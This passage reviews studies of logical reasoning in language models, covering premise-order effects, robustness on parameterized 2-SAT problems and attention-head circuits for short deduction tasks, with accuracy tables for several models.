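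The effect of written steps is easiest to see when the same model answers the same questions with and without them. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. They also tested a reworded version, which turns some premises around ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles the list. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in per cent:

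| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

The problems with 2,048 people also differed in presentation, so their length may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

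This task has an exact shortcut. The person at the front appears in only one premise, as the one in front, so a model can find the answer by looking up that premise, however long the line is. High scores therefore don't show that a model chains premises, and GPT-5.4's errors don't show a limit on how many steps it can chain. The errors show only that it uses neither method reliably when it answers directly.

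Some direct answers also depended on wording, which suggests a simple bias. GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% with "in front of" and "behind", but 70.9% when the researchers changed only these words to "left" and "right". It then answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although "yes" was right for only half of them.

### Does the order of the rules matter?

Forward chaining reaches the same conclusions whatever order the rules come in. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do too, using problems adapted from SimpleLogic. Every query was provable, and the models had to write a complete, valid proof. The table gives the share of valid proofs, in per cent, for proofs with 12 rules and no distractors:

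| Model | Rules in proof order | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The most common error was usually to rely on a fact that the problem neither stated nor implied. Chen, Chi and colleagues think that the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, even when a rule's premises had not yet been proved. In the running example, such a model might read *lonely → tired* first and assume *lonely*. This resembles a statistical shortcut, because the next rule in a text is often, but not necessarily, the next one needed. The error also shows that writing out steps doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts.

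These models have since been superseded, and later results on order are mixed. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the constraints lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ 32B from 42.5% to 35.8% on family-relationship puzzles and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles. Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but their premises were already in random order, so they did not test whether proof order helps. Turning the premises around had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5.

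Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following number mappings, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, among distractors. Models that were more accurate across orderings of the mappings also had hidden states that distinguished the orderings more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. The correlation doesn't show that encoding the order helps, and for three-step problems it became inconclusive after an adjustment for model size. Still, a trace of the order in a model's hidden states is not a sign that the model uses a shortcut.

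### Changing a problem without changing its answer

Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) varied more than order in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They used 2-SAT, in which every condition offers two alternatives, such as "room 1 is lit or room 2 is dark". The model must decide whether all the conditions can hold together and, if they can, give a solution.

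Each condition amounts to two rules, each with one premise. In the example, the rules are "if room 1 is dark, then room 2 is dark" and "if room 2 is lit, then room 1 is lit." The conditions contradict each other exactly when, for some statement, one chain of rules leads from the statement to its negation and another leads back. Programs can check this in linear time, so the researchers argue that the difficulty of the search can't explain failures on 2-SAT.

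At the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Es-Sebbani and colleagues described tests of ten models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. They wrote separate generators for contradictory and satisfiable problems and asked the models to think step by step. The table shows results for four of the models, in per cent. Each figure comes from only ten formulas in six wordings. The last two columns are for satisfiable problems made of linked equivalences.

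| Model | Contradictory, 5 conditions: right verdict | Contradictory, 20 | Contradictory, 100 | Satisfiable, 50: right verdict | Satisfiable, 50: valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 98.3 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 83.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100.0 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.7 | 93.3 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 8.3 |

Llama called 88.3% of the contradictory problems satisfiable, so its 93.3% accuracy on satisfiable ones mostly reflects a tendency to answer "satisfiable" either way. The other three models did much better on short contradictory problems, which they could not have done by always giving the same answer. Their low scores for solutions are harder to interpret, because a model may have a sound reason for its verdict and still invalidate its solution by getting one value wrong in a long list.

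The changes that preserved the answer had uneven effects on accuracy. Switching between six fixed sentence patterns made little difference, but turning the conditions into short spy, heist or detective stories lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Shuffling the conditions changed accuracy significantly in every family of problems, and raised it on the linked equivalences. Adding irrelevant conditions lowered accuracy in most families. When the second half of a problem repeated the first half with new names, the models did no better than on a problem of the same length without repetition.

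In one family of problems, some conditions only required statements to be true and others only required statements to be false. The problems were easier when one kind of condition dominated. Es-Sebbani and colleagues suggest that models may assign the majority value to every statement, which would be a statistical shortcut in the strict sense. The other results show that the models are unreliable but don't show what they compute, since a model that chains rules correctly would still fail if it misread a detective story.

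### Circuits for short logic problems

The best evidence that pretrained models do apply rules comes from interventions on very short problems. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses problems with two rules and three facts. In one problem, the first rule is that A or B implies C, and the second is that D implies E. The facts are that A and D are true and B is false, and the model must work out whether C is true.

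The models saw a few solved examples and then wrote a short proof. Gemma 2 9B got 83% of these proofs right and Mistral 7B 70%. Gemma 2 27B also had to handle rules with "and", and got 86% right. The researchers examined the moment before the first word of the proof, when the model must already have chosen the relevant fact. They found four groups of attention heads:

1. The first group finds the rule that concludes the queried statement.
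2. The second moves this information to the position where the answer begins.
3. The third looks up the relevant facts.
4. The fourth selects the fact that starts the proof.

For Gemma 2 9B, they changed the query from C to E and recorded the activity of all attention heads. They then ran the original problem but replaced the activity of all but 13 heads with the recorded activity. The model kept 94% of its normal preference for the right first word. Leaving any one of the four groups out of the 13 reduced this to 17% or less. Swapping the positions of the two rules also affected the heads that find the rule, as expected from their supposed role.

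This rules out a shortcut based on counting, because the two versions of the problem contain the same rules and facts and differ only in the query. The heads look up a rule from its conclusion and then check its premises, much like one step of backward chaining. But the problems need only one step, because neither rule uses the other's conclusion. They therefore have proof depth 1 under the definition used for SimpleLogic.

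Findings about small models may not apply to large pretrained ones, or vice versa. Three-layer transformers trained on the same task were almost perfect, but they didn't divide the work as neatly as the pretrained models did. They also started computing the answer early, whereas the pretrained models did little until they reached the question.

Chen, Yan and colleagues showed that facts, expressions and the query matter in successive layers of Qwen3, using a set of problems that included some requiring an intermediate value. They found the same sequence in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen3-14B, disabling the 64 attention heads most involved in looking up facts reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while disabling 64 random heads increased it by 0.04. The heads' roles were less distinct in the other model families, and in Mistral, disabling random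 heads also did serious damage.

The analysis included only pairs in which the model answered both versions of a problem correctly. With the facts listed first, this left about 75% of the pairs for Qwen3, but only 35% to 38% for Llama and Mistral. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so many of the Llama and Mistral pairs may be lucky guesses. The selection also leaves out the failures, where a shortcut would be easiest to detect.

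In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara object that studies of this kind often cannot rule out a sophisticated statistical shortcut that only approximates the logical procedure. To solve Hong and colleagues' problems, such a shortcut would have to find the right rule and the right facts, so it would differ little from applying the rule. The objection is stronger for two-step problems, where a model might combine the stated facts in some way other than chaining the rules. In Chen, Yan and colleagues' main patching example, the two prompts differ in a stated fact, so the test shows that the answer depends on that fact, but not that it depends on the intermediate value. Patching the intermediate value while keeping the facts the same would test whether it does.
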